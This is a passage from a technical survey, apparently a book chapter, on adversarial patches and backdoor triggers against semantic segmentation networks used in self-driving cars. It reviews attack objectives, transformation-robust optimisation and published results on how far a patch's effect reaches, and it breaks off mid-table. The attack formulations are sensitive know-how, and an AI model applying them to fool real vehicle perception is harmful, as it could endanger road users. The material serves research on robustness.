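# Adversarial patches against semantic segmentation, and whether they work from a distance

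## How segmentation networks label pixels, and what a patch attack is

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, car or building, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving systems use it to separate drivable surface from obstacles, and hospitals use it to outline organs and tumours in scans. An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded pattern that an attacker places in a scene, or pastes into an image, to make an unmodified model err. In a segmentation network, these errors are wrongly labelled pixels, which may lie outside the patch.

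A printed pattern on a house wall might make a segmentation network label the pixels of a car as road, even when the car is parked some way from the pattern in the same camera image. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) describes nearly this scene, in which a sticker on a building makes the network label nearby cars and pedestrians as the closest background class.

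Researchers disagree about how far a patch's effect can reach. Some hold that a patch mainly corrupts the labels around it. Others hold that the network components that gather context from the whole image also spread the patch's effect to distant objects. A third body of work produces distant effects by tampering with the training data, so that the trained model responds to a chosen object elsewhere in the scene. Judging these claims requires knowing how a network labels a pixel and how much of the image it uses to do so.

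### From an image to a label map

Modern segmentation networks descend from the fully convolutional network (FCN). *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) built the FCN from ordinary image classifiers. A classifier passes the picture through a stack of convolutions. Each convolution slides a small filter over a grid of numbers and produces a new grid, in which each cell summarises a small neighbourhood of the previous grid. Some layers skip positions as they slide the filter, so the grids get smaller. The last layers then merge everything into a single list of class scores, which loses the information about where things are.

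Long and colleagues turned those last layers into convolutions too. The network then outputs a coarse grid with one score per class in each cell, instead of a single list of scores. Converted this way, the early classifier AlexNet turns a 500×500 image into a 10×10 grid. Interpolation stretches the grid back to the size of the image, and each pixel takes the class with the highest score. The first FCNs had one cell in the final grid for every 32 pixels of input, which blurred thin objects, so Long and colleagues added links from earlier, finer layers. Many later networks keep a finer grid throughout, with one cell for every 8 pixels.

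A pixel's receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence its label. The field grows with every layer. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three 3×3 convolutions in a row, which produce a 7×7 field. Layers that skip positions widen the receptive field faster. Long and colleagues give a field 404 pixels across for the FCN built on the 16-layer VGG classifier.

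Pixels outside the receptive field don't affect the output, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, so optimising a patch there cannot help an attacker. Inside the field, influence is very uneven. In the earlier example of three 3×3 convolutions, the seven inputs along one line of pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

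With many layers this profile approaches a Gaussian bell curve. For $n$ layers of $k \times k$ filters with equal weights and no skipping, Luo and colleagues derive a spread (one standard deviation) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

With 3×3 filters, 24 layers can draw on pixels up to 24 positions away, but the spread is only 4. With 96 layers, the limit rises to 96 but the spread only to 8. The formula describes an idealised network, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grows during training, so it doesn't reliably predict distances in a trained model. Still, the effective field is smaller than the theoretical one. Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015), in *ParseNet*, measured the difference by sliding a small patch of random noise across an image and recording where it changed the response of a unit near the top of the network. The theoretical field was 404 pixels square,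 but the area where the noise had a noticeable effect covered barely a quarter of the image.

That experiment resembles a patch attack, but it uses random noise, which shows the effect of a typical disturbance. An attacker instead searches for a pattern whose many small influences all push in the same direction. The quarter-image figure therefore indicates where influence is strong, but it doesn't limit what an optimised pattern could do further out.

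### How context modules lengthen the reach

Network designers saw the short practical reach as a defect because a pixel's surroundings help identify it. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) shows an FCN labelling a boat as a car because of its shape, although cars are rarely on rivers. Designers addressed this by adding a context module, which uses information from distant pixels to label each pixel. Three kinds of context module matter for patch attacks.

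Dilated convolution (also called atrous convolution, from the French for "with holes") spreads out a filter's sampling points, skipping $r-1$ cells between one point and the next at dilation rate $r$. *DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016) gives the resulting width of a $k \times k$ filter as $k + (k-1)(r-1)$. A 3×3 filter at rate 12 spans 3 + 2×11 = 25 cells. If each cell stands for 8 pixels, that is 200 pixels of the input, or about a fifth of the width of a 1,024-pixel-wide image. The filter still samples only nine of the 625 cells in its span, the centre cell and eight others, the nearest of which are 96 pixels from the centre. But each sampled cell has its own receptive field, so the filter also receives some information from the gaps between sampling points.

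In *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) ran three atrous filters side by side, at rates of 12, 24 and 36 when each cell of the feature map stands for an 8-by-8 block of pixels. At rate 36 a filter spans 73 cells, but their feature map was only 65 cells across. When the filter is centred on the middle cell, all its outer sampling points fall on blank padding, and only the centre point contributes to the result. They added global average pooling to deal with this.

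Pooling averages the features over a region and gives that average to every position in it. When the region is the entire image, as in *ParseNet*, every pixel can affect every label, so the theoretical receptive field covers the whole image. PSPNet, the network of Zhao and colleagues, pools over the whole image and over 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 grids of bins at the same time. This raised its accuracy score on clean images from the ADE20K scene benchmark from 37.23 to 41.68 per cent.

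Averaging also dilutes a patch's effect. A 512×1,024 image divided into 8×8-pixel cells has 64×128 = 8,192 cells. A patch on one per cent of the image covers about 82 of them, and if only those cells change, the global average moves by one hundredth of their mean change. Each bin in the 6×6 grid holds about 228 cells, so the same patch, if it lies within one bin, makes up more than a third of that bin's average, but that average is mostly fed back to the same part of the image. The patch therefore has a much weaker effect on the far side of the image, unless it can drive the features beneath it to extreme values.

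Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and the network computes the weights from the image. PSANet, as Nakka and Salzmann describe it, connects each cell's features to those of all other cells, and DANet sums the features at all positions with learned weighting. A distant patch could in principle avoid dilution by receiving a large weight. Pooling and full attention therefore let a patch affect pixels that would be out of its reach in a network with a limited receptive field, but only experiments can show how strong the effect is. Nakka and Salzmann found networks that rely heavily on context much easier to fool from a distance than a plain FCN.

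### What the attacker optimises

Nakka and Salzmann state the attack with two masks, each a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image. The perturbation mask $M$ marks the pixels the attacker may change, and the fooling mask $F$ marks the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. In the street scene $M$ covers the pattern on the wall and $F$ covers the car. Write $X$ for the image, $f$ for the network, $\delta$ for the change, and $J$ for a penalty that is small when the network's output at pixel $j$ agrees with a given label. The attacker then looks for

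$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(y^{t}_j,\, f(X + M\odot\delta)_j\big) \;+ \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y^{pred}_j,\, f(X + M\odot\delta)_j\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so any change outside $M$ is removed. The first sum rewards giving pixels in $F$ the desired label $y^t$, here road. The second rewards keeping every other pixel at $y^{pred}$, the label the network gave it before the attack. The second sum makes the attack stealthy, because a pattern that turned the whole street into road would easily satisfy the first sum, but a monitoring system would notice the resulting map at once. Since $y^{pred}$ comes from the network itself, the attacker doesn't need to annotate the scene by hand.

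The attack is indirect when $M$ and $F$ do not overlap, that is, when $M \odot F = 0$. A sticker on the car's door would be a direct attack. The definition sets no minimum distance, so a pattern that touches the car's outline is still indirect as long as none of it lies on the car.

Nakka and Salzmann solve this problem with projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how a small change in each permitted pixel would affect the total penalty, changes the pixels slightly to lower it, trims the changes back to the permitted size, and repeats, for up to 100 rounds in their case. The two sums can conflict because the pixels whose labels should stay the same usually far outnumber those whose labels should change. In the preprint, Nakka and Salzmann therefore ignore the penalty wherever the network already gives the wanted label with at least 0.3 confidence, so the search can work on the remaining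 pixels.

The "permitted size" of a change differs between these experiments and a printed patch. In most of their experiments, the change to each pixel is too small to notice, but $M$ may include all the road, buildings and other static parts of the scene. A printed patch covers a small area and replaces what was there, so the attacked image is $(1-M)\odot X + M\odot p$, where $p$ can be any pattern a printer can produce. The same masks describe both cases, but success with faint noise over half the street is weak evidence that a poster on one wall would work.

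### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and must either query the model or build the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Nakka and Salzmann justify the white-box setting by arguing that a defence should face the strongest attack, that an attacker can often extract a close copy of a deployed model, and that black-box attacks had transferred poorly between segmentation architectures, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. The first reason is sound for designing defences, but white-box results give only an upper estimate of the danger on a real street. *OmniPatch* (2026) presents a single patch meant to transfer between transformer-based and convolutional segmentation networks.

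A targeted attack tries to produce a specific wrong label, as in the equation above. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, so the first sum becomes $-J(y^{pred}_j, \cdot)$, which pushes the network away from its original label without specifying a new one. Untargeted attacks succeed more easily but are less useful to an attacker who wants the car to disappear, since a car mislabelled as a truck is still an obstacle.

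The patch described so far is optimised for one image, whereas a universal patch is optimised over many so that it also works on unseen ones. The attacker averages the objective over a training set, using the same $p$ for every image. Brown and colleagues showed in 2017 that such patches exist for classifiers. Nakka and Salzmann trained one for segmentation on 100 street images and tested it on 400 others. They always placed it in the centre of the image because learning its position proved unstable. They set $F$ to the entire image, including the patch's own area, so by the definition above the attack is not indirect.

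A moving car makes the attack harder still, because the pattern on the wall grows, shifts and tilts from frame to frame in the camera's view, and the light changes. Expectation over transformation (EOT) accounts for these changes during optimisation. In each round the attacker draws a random position, scale and brightness, renders the patch accordingly, computes the penalty, and adjusts the patch to improve its average result over many draws. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that perturbations optimised with EOT can survive a chosen range of transformations. The attacker chooses that range, and the patch may or may not work from viewing angles that were never sampled.

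### Patches, triggers and the word "target"

Unlike the attacks above, a backdoor attack changes the model itself. *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who cannot tamper with the model directly but can upload doctored images and annotations, which a developer then unknowingly uses for training. The trained model behaves normally until a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, appears in the image. The backdoor is the planted behaviour that the trigger sets off.

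A patch and a trigger work for different reasons, though they can look alike in a photograph and both may sit far from the car. A patch exploits weights that clean training produced, so its pattern has to be computed and usually doesn't resemble any particular object. A trigger works because the training data taught the model to respond to it, so it can be an ordinary object. *ConSeg* uses a motorcycle cut out of another street image, which a cleanly trained network would label as a motorcycle. A trigger that works at long range is therefore no evidence that a patch could do the same to an unmodified model.

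In both kinds of attack, the victim class is the class whose pixels the attacker wants mislabelled (car), and the target class is the label the attacker wants them to receive (road). Papers use these terms inconsistently. Nakka and Salzmann call the cars "targeted objects". Abbasi and colleagues define both terms as above, but later suggest placing triggers "even in distant regions from the target class". Read literally, that would mean far from the road, which is difficult in a street scene and would achieve nothing. A phrase like "far from the target class" usually means far from the victim class, so the following chapters use "victim class" in such cases.

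### Counting the damage

Two measures recur. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked pixels that end up mislabelled. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) compares two label maps class by class: the number of pixels that both maps give to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them gives to it, averaged over classes. Lower mIoU under attack means more damage. Here is a street of sixteen pixels, with W for wall, C for car and R for road:

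```
before       after
W W W W      W W W W
W W C C      W W W C
R R C C      R R R R
R R R R      R R R R
```

The same attack gets five different scores, depending on the metric and what it counts. The fooled region $F$ is the four car pixels. Three of them changed, so the untargeted ASR is 75 per cent. Only two became road, so the targeted ASR is 50 per cent. Over the whole map, the IoU is 6/7 for wall, 1/4 for car and 6/8 for road, which gives an mIoU of 0.62. Inside $F$ alone, the IoU for car is still 1/4, but wall and road score zero because no pixel there was wall or road before the attack. The mIoU is then 0.08 over all three classes, or 0.25 counting only the classes present before the attack.

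Published definitions differ in these ways. Nakka and Salzmann compute both measures only inside $F$. Their targeted ASR is the percentage of pixels that take the target label, and their untargeted ASR is the percentage whose predicted label changes. For attacks, their mIoU compares the network's output with its own output on the clean image, so 1.00 means the attack changed no predictions there, even if the network was inaccurate to begin with. Abbasi and colleagues define ASR more loosely, as the proportion of pixels "successfully manipulated by the attack" on test images containing the trigger, and report mIoU as a measure of segmentation accuracy.

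Most of the street experiments use Cityscapes, a set of annotated urban street images with 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Nakka and Salzmann work at 512×1,024 pixels, while Abbasi and colleagues shrink the images to 256×256. For their targeted attacks, Nakka and Salzmann used only the 150 validation images in which vehicles cover at least 8 per cent of the picture, because results on very small regions might be misleading. Their targeted success rates therefore describe scenes with large or numerous vehicles, and may not hold for the small, distant car in the opening example.

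## The view that a patch mainly affects the area around it

Researchers who test patches as physical objects tend to find that errors occur mostly near the patch. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa made the fullest case for this in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022). They pasted patches into street photographs, placed them on billboards in a driving simulator and printed one as a poster. They concluded that the impact is "often spatially confined to areas of the image around the patch", though their tables contain exceptions.

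The strong influence of nearby pixels and the dilution caused by pooling give some reason to expect a local effect. Rossolini and colleagues add two arguments about realism. First, cars need networks that process high-resolution images quickly, and these usually lack the long chains of context modules found in slower networks. Second, an attacker who can alter individual pixels inside the car's computer has more effective ways to attack the car than fooling its segmentation network. They therefore discount the contrary result of Nakka and Salzmann, who used digital noise to change the labels of distant cars when attacking networks not built for real-time use. Rossolini and colleagues limit their claim to fast networks and printable objects, and allow that other networks may be easier to fool from a distance.

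### Why attackers put patches on or beside the object

Most attackers don't try to make a patch work from a distance. *AdvScene* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate patches in reconstructed real scenes, describes patches as going "on or near a target object". *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises the patch as a manhole cover, so it lies in the road. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put theirs on the roof of the vehicle they want to hide from an overhead camera. Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, put the patch in the middle of the largest rectangle that fits inside the object.

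A nearby patch has more effect mainly because more of its signal reaches the labels it is meant to change. In the idealised 96-layer network described earlier, a pixel 8 positions from the one being labelled has about 61 per cent of the centre pixel's influence, and a pixel 24 positions away about 1 per cent. To have the same effect in such a network, a distant patch would have to be far larger or rely on a context module.

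There are also practical reasons to change only the object. Kontár and Horváth point out that the attacker then needs no access to its surroundings. A decal also travels with the car, whereas a poster on a wall can only affect cars that appear in the same camera image.

Because patches are often placed this way, many published successes are poor evidence about reach. A patch on a car door covers part of the car, and hiding that part may itself change some labels. Researchers therefore need a control, such as a random pattern of the same size in the same place, to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of covering something up. They also need to look at pixels outside the patch. The Pisa group did both, and their untargeted attack rewarded errors anywhere in the image, which makes it a fairer test of distance than a sticker on the object. Patches placed away from the object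 can succeed against detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. Shrestha and colleagues cite an aerial study by Lian and colleagues in which a patch in the background suppressed detection.

### A loss that favours pixels not yet fooled

A patch may have only local effects because the attacker optimised it badly. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues addressed one likely cause, the loss function, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, presented in January 2022.

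Attackers usually use cross-entropy as the loss. If the network gives the correct class of a pixel the probability $p$, the cross-entropy is $-\log p$, and an untargeted attacker changes the patch to increase the average over all pixels. The slope of $-\log p$ with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class has size $1-p$. This is 0.01 for a pixel labelled correctly with 99 per cent confidence, and 0.95 for a pixel where the probability of the correct class has fallen to 5 per cent. The optimisation therefore mostly lowers $p$ further for pixels that are already mislabelled. Rossolini and colleagues argue that this makes cross-entropy less effective against regions far from the patch.

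Their remedy has four steps. They begin by discarding the patch's own pixels, since the attacker gains nothing from changing labels there. They then collect the remaining pixels that the network still labels correctly. With $\mathcal{N}$ for all pixels, $\tilde{\mathcal{N}}$ for those in the patch, $y_i$ for the correct label of pixel $i$ and $SS_i(\tilde{x})$ for its predicted label in the patched image, this set is

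$$\Upsilon = \{\, i \in \mathcal{N}\setminus\tilde{\mathcal{N}} \;:\; SS_i(\tilde{x}) = y_i \,\}.$$

Next, they add up the cross-entropy separately for the pixels in $\Upsilon$ and for the pixels outside the patch that are already wrong. Call the two sums $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$. Finally, they compute how each sum changes with the patch $\delta$, scale both gradients to length one, and mix them:

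$$\gamma\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L_{\text{right}}}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L_{\text{right}}\rVert} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L_{\text{wrong}}}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L_{\text{wrong}}\rVert}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{|\Upsilon|}{|\mathcal{N}\setminus\tilde{\mathcal{N}}|}.$$

(Both papers describe the two sums the other way round at one point, but the definition of $\Upsilon$ settles which is which.)

The scaling keeps pixels that are already misclassified from dominating the loss. $\gamma$ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still classified correctly. When that share is 90 per cent, the correct pixels get nine tenths of the weight, and when it falls to half, the two groups are weighted equally. The full loss also has two terms that favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

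In a test on ICNet with EOT, this loss reached its final strength after about 25 passes over the training images, while cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200. It also did more damage at every setting of $\gamma$ that Nesti and colleagues tried. The loss has no term for distance, but it gives distant pixels more weight than cross-entropy does because they are usually the ones that remain correct. A local effect is therefore stronger evidence that patches mainly affect the area around them when the attacker has used a loss like this one.

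### Fitting the patch to one billboard

Standard EOT shifts and scales the patch at random, which doesn't reproduce the slanted four-sided shape of a roadside billboard or the way that shape changes as a car approaches. For their Cityscapes patches, Nesti and colleagues varied the size between 80 and 120 per cent, added noise, and shifted the patch by up to half its own width and height from the centre of the image. They kept the shifts small because this made the optimisation more stable.

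Their "scene-specific" attack replaces the random placement with the correct geometry. The attacker picks one billboard and collects images of it from many positions nearby, recording the camera's position and lens parameters each time. Nesti and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA, which supplies these values, and collected 150 training images per billboard. In the standard camera model, a corner of the billboard at position $X$ in the world falls at

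$$K(RX + t)$$

in the image, after division by the third coordinate. Here $R$ and $t$ describe the direction and position of the camera, and $K$ describes its lens. Once the attacker knows where the corners fall, they can warp the patch to fit, vary its brightness, contrast and noise at random, paste it in, and compute the loss over many viewpoints.

For the test, the researchers put the finished patch on the billboard inside the simulator and rendered new images. The simulator applied its own lighting and perspective, which made the test closer to using a printed poster than pasting pixels into a photograph would be. To get this precision, the attacker needs a three-dimensional model of the street. Nesti and colleagues had no such model of their own city, so they optimised their printed poster with standard EOT.

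### From pasted patches to a printed poster

Nesti and colleagues in Pisa attacked ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, which were leading real-time networks at the time. All three process an image along parallel branches, some to preserve fine detail and others to gather context. Their first experiment also included PSPNet, a slower network that uses pyramid pooling.

They optimised each universal patch on 250 Cityscapes training images and tested it on the full validation set, at 1,024×2,048 pixels. The three patch sizes cover about 2, 4 and 9 per cent of the image. Each cell below gives the mIoU for a random patch, a patch optimised with EOT, and a patch optimised without EOT in a fixed central position.

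| Network | 150×300 pixels | 200×400 pixels | 300×600 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.70 / 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.38 / 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 0.63 / 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.19 / 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.73 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 0.76 / 0.42 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.01 / 0.00 |

Rossolini and colleagues repeated the EOT experiment on the three real-time networks and scored only the pixels outside the patch. The random patch made little difference, but the largest optimised patch lowered ICNet's score from 0.75 to 0.43, BiSeNet's from 0.65 to 0.22 and DDRNet's from 0.76 to 0.53. Covering part of the scene therefore cannot explain these drops.

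Some of these figures fit badly with a local effect. PSPNet scored 0.01 with the largest EOT patch, which covers less than a tenth of the image, so labels must have been wrong almost everywhere. Its mean accuracy, the share of correct pixels averaged over the classes, was 0.06. A network that gave every pixel the same label would have a mean accuracy of about 0.05, since Cityscapes has 19 classes. Nesti and colleagues left PSPNet out of the later tests because they were interested in real-time performance, so their conclusion about locality is based on the three faster networks. The largest patch without EOT still reduced two of those, BiSeNet and DDRNet, to 0.05 and 0.09. The design of these networks evidently doesn't prevent widespread errors when the attacker controls the patch's exact pixels and position.

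The patches did less damage in the simulator, where the researchers placed them on billboards measuring 3.75 by 7.5 metres and first retrained the networks on simulated images. Patches optimised without EOT, which had been the strongest when pasted into photographs, had almost no effect. Across the nine combinations of network and scene, they lowered mIoU by at most 0.02 compared with a random pattern. Patches with EOT lowered it by about 0.05 on average. Scene-specific patches lowered it by about 0.06 on average, with results ranging from 0.02 for BiSeNet in two scenes to 0.13 for BiSeNet in the third scene and DDRNet in one of the other two.

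Rossolini and colleagues then put patches on two billboards at once, doubling the attacked area. The scene-specific average rose only to 0.07, and the EOT average fell to about 0.01. The two experiments used different street layouts, so the comparison is rough. But an attacker with twice the area should be able to do at least as much damage, so the drop for EOT suggests that the optimiser failed to find good patterns.

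For the printed test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 images by driving through their city with a dashboard camera, then optimised a patch against ICNet, which performed well on those images. They printed the patch as a 1-by-2-metre poster, along with a random pattern for comparison. The optimised poster, unlike the random one, changed a considerable area of the label map, but parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels. The effect grew as the car approached. They judged that in most cases, both in the simulator and on the street, the patch "only affected the proximity of the attacked surface".

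### Which measurements show that the errors were near

The mIoU tables alone cannot show whether a patch mainly affects the area around it, because a score averaged over an image stays the same whether the wrong pixels surround the patch or lie in the opposite corner. The direct evidence in the main text of both papers is label maps, which show errors clustered around the billboard or poster. The maps are persuasive as examples, but they don't give the share of errors at each distance from the patch.

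The frames from the drive towards the poster come closest to a measurement. Rossolini and colleagues had no correct labels for their own street, so they ran the network on each frame twice, once as filmed and once with the poster covered in white, and counted the pixels outside the poster whose labels differed. In the earlier frames, when the car was further away, the share of changed pixels was below 15 per cent. The accompanying maps show where the labels changed.

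The trend in these frames concerns the distance from the camera to the poster, not the distance from the poster to the mislabelled pixels. From far off, a poster fills fewer pixels and loses its fine texture. Shrestha and colleagues calculate this loss for a square patch 2 metres wide with 256 printed dots along each side. When each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, it spans about seven dots, and the camera averages them together. A distant poster may therefore do little because its pattern is missing from the image, regardless of how far from a patch the network's predictions can be affected.

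An experiment that Rossolini and colleagues designed for another purpose provides better support for locality. They split the Cityscapes patch into two smaller ones with roughly the same total area and centred one in each half of the image. For ICNet and DDRNet, the pair did more damage than the single patch at every size. At the largest size, ICNet's score fell to 0.21 with the pair and 0.43 with the single patch, while DDRNet's fell to 0.35 with the pair and 0.53 with the single patch. A local effect would produce this result, because more of the image is near a patch when there are two of them set apart. The BiSeNet results fit less well, since the small and medium pairs did less damage than a single patch.

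The results of their targeted attacks are mixed. In these attacks, the attacker tries to make one class disappear, either by turning it into a chosen class or by giving each of its pixels the label of the nearest pixel of another class. Rossolini and colleagues found this very hard with a single patch, so they used two, with a total area of 300×600 pixels, and optimised them separately for each image. Averaged over 100 such attacks, trying to turn road into sidewalk lowered the IoU for road from 0.97 to 0.00 on DDRNet and from 0.96 to 0.07 on BiSeNet, but only from 0.96 to 0.81 on ICNet. Road usually stretches across much of a street image, so some of the errors on DDRNet and BiSeNet must have been well away from the patches.

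Patches meant to remove cars from the segmentation lowered the IoU for cars from 0.86 to 0.45 on ICNet, from 0.86 to 0.44 on BiSeNet and from 0.90 to 0.30 on DDRNet. Without the distance from each car to the nearest patch, we can't tell whether the cars that the models still segmented were the ones far from a patch.

### A cylinder that segments as a cube

Kontár and Horváth used much simpler scenes and put their patches directly on the objects. They generated 25,200 images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, each 320×240 pixels, and trained a small U-Net to label every pixel as one of the three shapes or as background. A U-Net is a network that shrinks the image to extract features and then enlarges it again. On 100 test images they optimised a patch to make the network assign a chosen object to a different class. They also drew a few target maps by hand, including one in which part of an object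 vanished. They report that 95 per cent of the output pixels changed as intended.

For the printed version, they simulated one arrangement of objects under many viewpoints, camera distances and lighting conditions, and optimised a single patch to make the network label a cylinder as a cube under all of them. During the optimisation, they shifted the patch slightly and averaged neighbouring pixels so that the pattern didn't depend on individual pixels. They then printed the patch and attached it to a real blue cylinder, and the network labelled the cylinder's pixels as cube. The network had been trained only on simulated images, so the attack worked despite both the printing and the change from simulation to photographs.

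Kontár and Horváth give one printed example and no success rate, and say the question needs more study. The example shows that a printed patch can change most of an object's labels in an unmodified segmentation network. It cannot show how far the effect extends, because the patch was on the object.

They also offer a theoretical argument for a spatial limit. Suppose a network distinguishes $D$ classes. A region of $W \times H$ pixels then has $D^{WH}$ possible label maps. A network built from simple units that are either off or linear divides its possible inputs into a finite number $R$ of pieces, and behaves linearly within each. If each piece yields at most one label map, a patch can produce every possible map in the region only if

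$$D^{WH} \le R.$$

For a 2×2 patch on the segmentation network DeepLabv3, they put $R$ at no more than $10^{584}$. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, this means the patch can fully control a region of at most about 21×21 pixels. For a 20×20 patch, the limit is 194×194 pixels.

The assumption that each linear piece of the network gives only one label map is wrong, because two class scores can cross within a piece and change the predicted class. The conclusion still holds by a simpler count. A 2×2 colour patch holds 12 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are only about $10^{29}$ possible patches. For a given image, they can produce at most that many label maps, which is enough to fully control only 22 pixels.

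This limits how freely an attacker can choose the labels, but not how far from the patch those labels can be. An attacker who wants a car to be labelled as road needs only one suitable label map, or any of the many that are close enough. In Kontár and Horváth's Cityscapes example, a 2×2 patch on the lamp of a parked car changed the labels of 7,461 pixels, the area of a square about 86 pixels wide. They put the limit of full control for that network at 21×21.

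### Whether the network or the optimiser sets the limit

The Pisa experiments used older networks, and newer ones could behave differently. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) tested the transformer SegFormer and six real-time convolutional networks, including three versions of the more recent PIDNet. They placed a 200×200 patch, about 2 per cent of the image, in the centre of Cityscapes images and compared it with random noise. Their loss counts only the pixels that the network still classifies correctly, which is a simpler form of the Pisa group's idea. The mIoU of PIDNet-L fell from 0.90 to 0.79, and that of ICNet from 0.66 to 0.62.

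Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the errors stay near the patch in convolutional networks and spread further in SegFormer. They base this on the label maps of four example images, for SegFormer and three of the convolutional networks. The three don't include BiSeNetV2, which had by far the largest drop among the convolutional networks, from 0.68 to 0.30. That drop is large for a patch of this size, and BiSeNetV2's label maps would have been the most useful test of the claim.

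The requirements placed on a patch may also weaken its distant effect. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on simulated aerial images with the smallest version of SegFormer. Their printable universal patch, 2 metres square, removed 11.1 per cent of the vehicle pixels it covered and only 1.9 per cent of those elsewhere on the vehicle. They tried several other losses, including one that rewarded only errors outside the patch, but none raised the share removed elsewhere on the vehicle above 2.0 per cent.

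They then kept the original loss and optimised a separate patch for each of 24 images. Without printing constraints, these patches removed 47.0 per cent of the vehicle pixels that lay away from the decal, compared with 6.5 per cent for a universal patch tested on the same images. With printing constraints, the figures were 26.2 and 3.0 per cent. The universal patch's effect was therefore so local mainly because one pattern had to work on every image, not because of the network's structure or the choice of loss.

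The results of Rossolini and colleagues' targeted attacks suggest the same conclusion. Patches made for a single image lowered DDRNet's IoU for sidewalk from 0.84 to 0.08, whereas a universal pair lowered it only from 0.90 to 0.52. On ICNet, the universal pair barely worked, lowering the IoU from 0.84 to 0.71.

This finding weakens locality as a claim about networks, but much less as a claim about practical attacks. Nobody can print a new decal for every video frame, and Shrestha and colleagues describe their single-image patches as an upper bound rather than an attack. Their "away" pixels also belong to the vehicle that carries the decal, so the experiment doesn't show that such a patch could change the labels of another car across the street.

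They also tested printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, which they photographed with and without the patch. Their attack success rate is the share of vehicles that the network finds in the clean image and misses in the patched one. None of the printed decals succeeded, but the sample was small enough that the true rate could be as high as 0.133, which is above the 0.121 their simulation had predicted. The test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the simulated result.

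It also doesn't change the conclusion from 2022. Like the Pisa poster and the patched cylinder, it gives no example of a printed patch that changes how an unmodified network labels a distant object. Printed triggers for backdoored models are a separate case.

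## The view that context carries a patch's effect to distant objects

The evidence that a pattern can change labels far away comes from digital experiments, in which researchers alter pixel values directly, without printing or photographing anything. Nakka and Salzmann, who made the main case, argue that a context module, which helps a network recognise a boat by the river around it, also means that a disturbance in the river can change the boat's label. If they are right, noise far from a car should make networks with context modules mislabel the car but have little effect on a plain FCN. *IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) later presented a patch meant to produce a chosen label at a chosen distant spot. Its success rates are high, but Mirsky let the patches take pixel values that may not exist in any real image.

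### Altering the street to relabel the traffic

Nakka and Salzmann divided the 19 Cityscapes classes into two groups. Eight are dynamic (person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle) and eleven are static, including road, building, vegetation and sky. The attacker may change only static pixels, and wants every dynamic pixel to take the label of the nearest static region, so that the result looks like the label map of an empty street. For example, a car becomes road, and a pedestrian in front of a house may become building.

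They attacked five networks. FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all extract features with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and differ mainly in the context module that follows, which FCN lacks. Comparing these three therefore best isolates the effect of context. DANet uses attention, as PSANet does, but according to the preprint's supplement, it has a 101-layer ResNet. DRN relies on dilated convolutions and has only 22 layers.

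In the first experiment the attacker could alter every static pixel in the image, but could change each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The attack still gave the wanted label to 85 per cent of the dynamic pixels on both PSPNet and PSANet, 79 per cent on DANet, 56 per cent on DRN and 29 per cent on FCN. With the limit raised to 0.5, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet reached 90 per cent, where the search stops by design, while FCN reached only 61 per cent. Much of this noise was right beside the cars, so the experiment shows that context helps an indirect attack, but not at what distance it stops helping.

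### How success falls with distance

To measure how far the effect reaches, Nakka and Salzmann then left every static pixel within $d$ pixels of a dynamic object unchanged. Each cell below gives the targeted ASR in the dynamic regions, followed by the mIoU between the labels there before and after the attack. The $\ell_\infty$ version of the attack, used here, changes no colour value by more than 0.5.

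| Network | $d = 0$ | $d = 50$ | $d = 100$ | $d = 150$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% / 0.11 | 2% / 0.77 | 0% / 0.98 | 0% / 1.00 |
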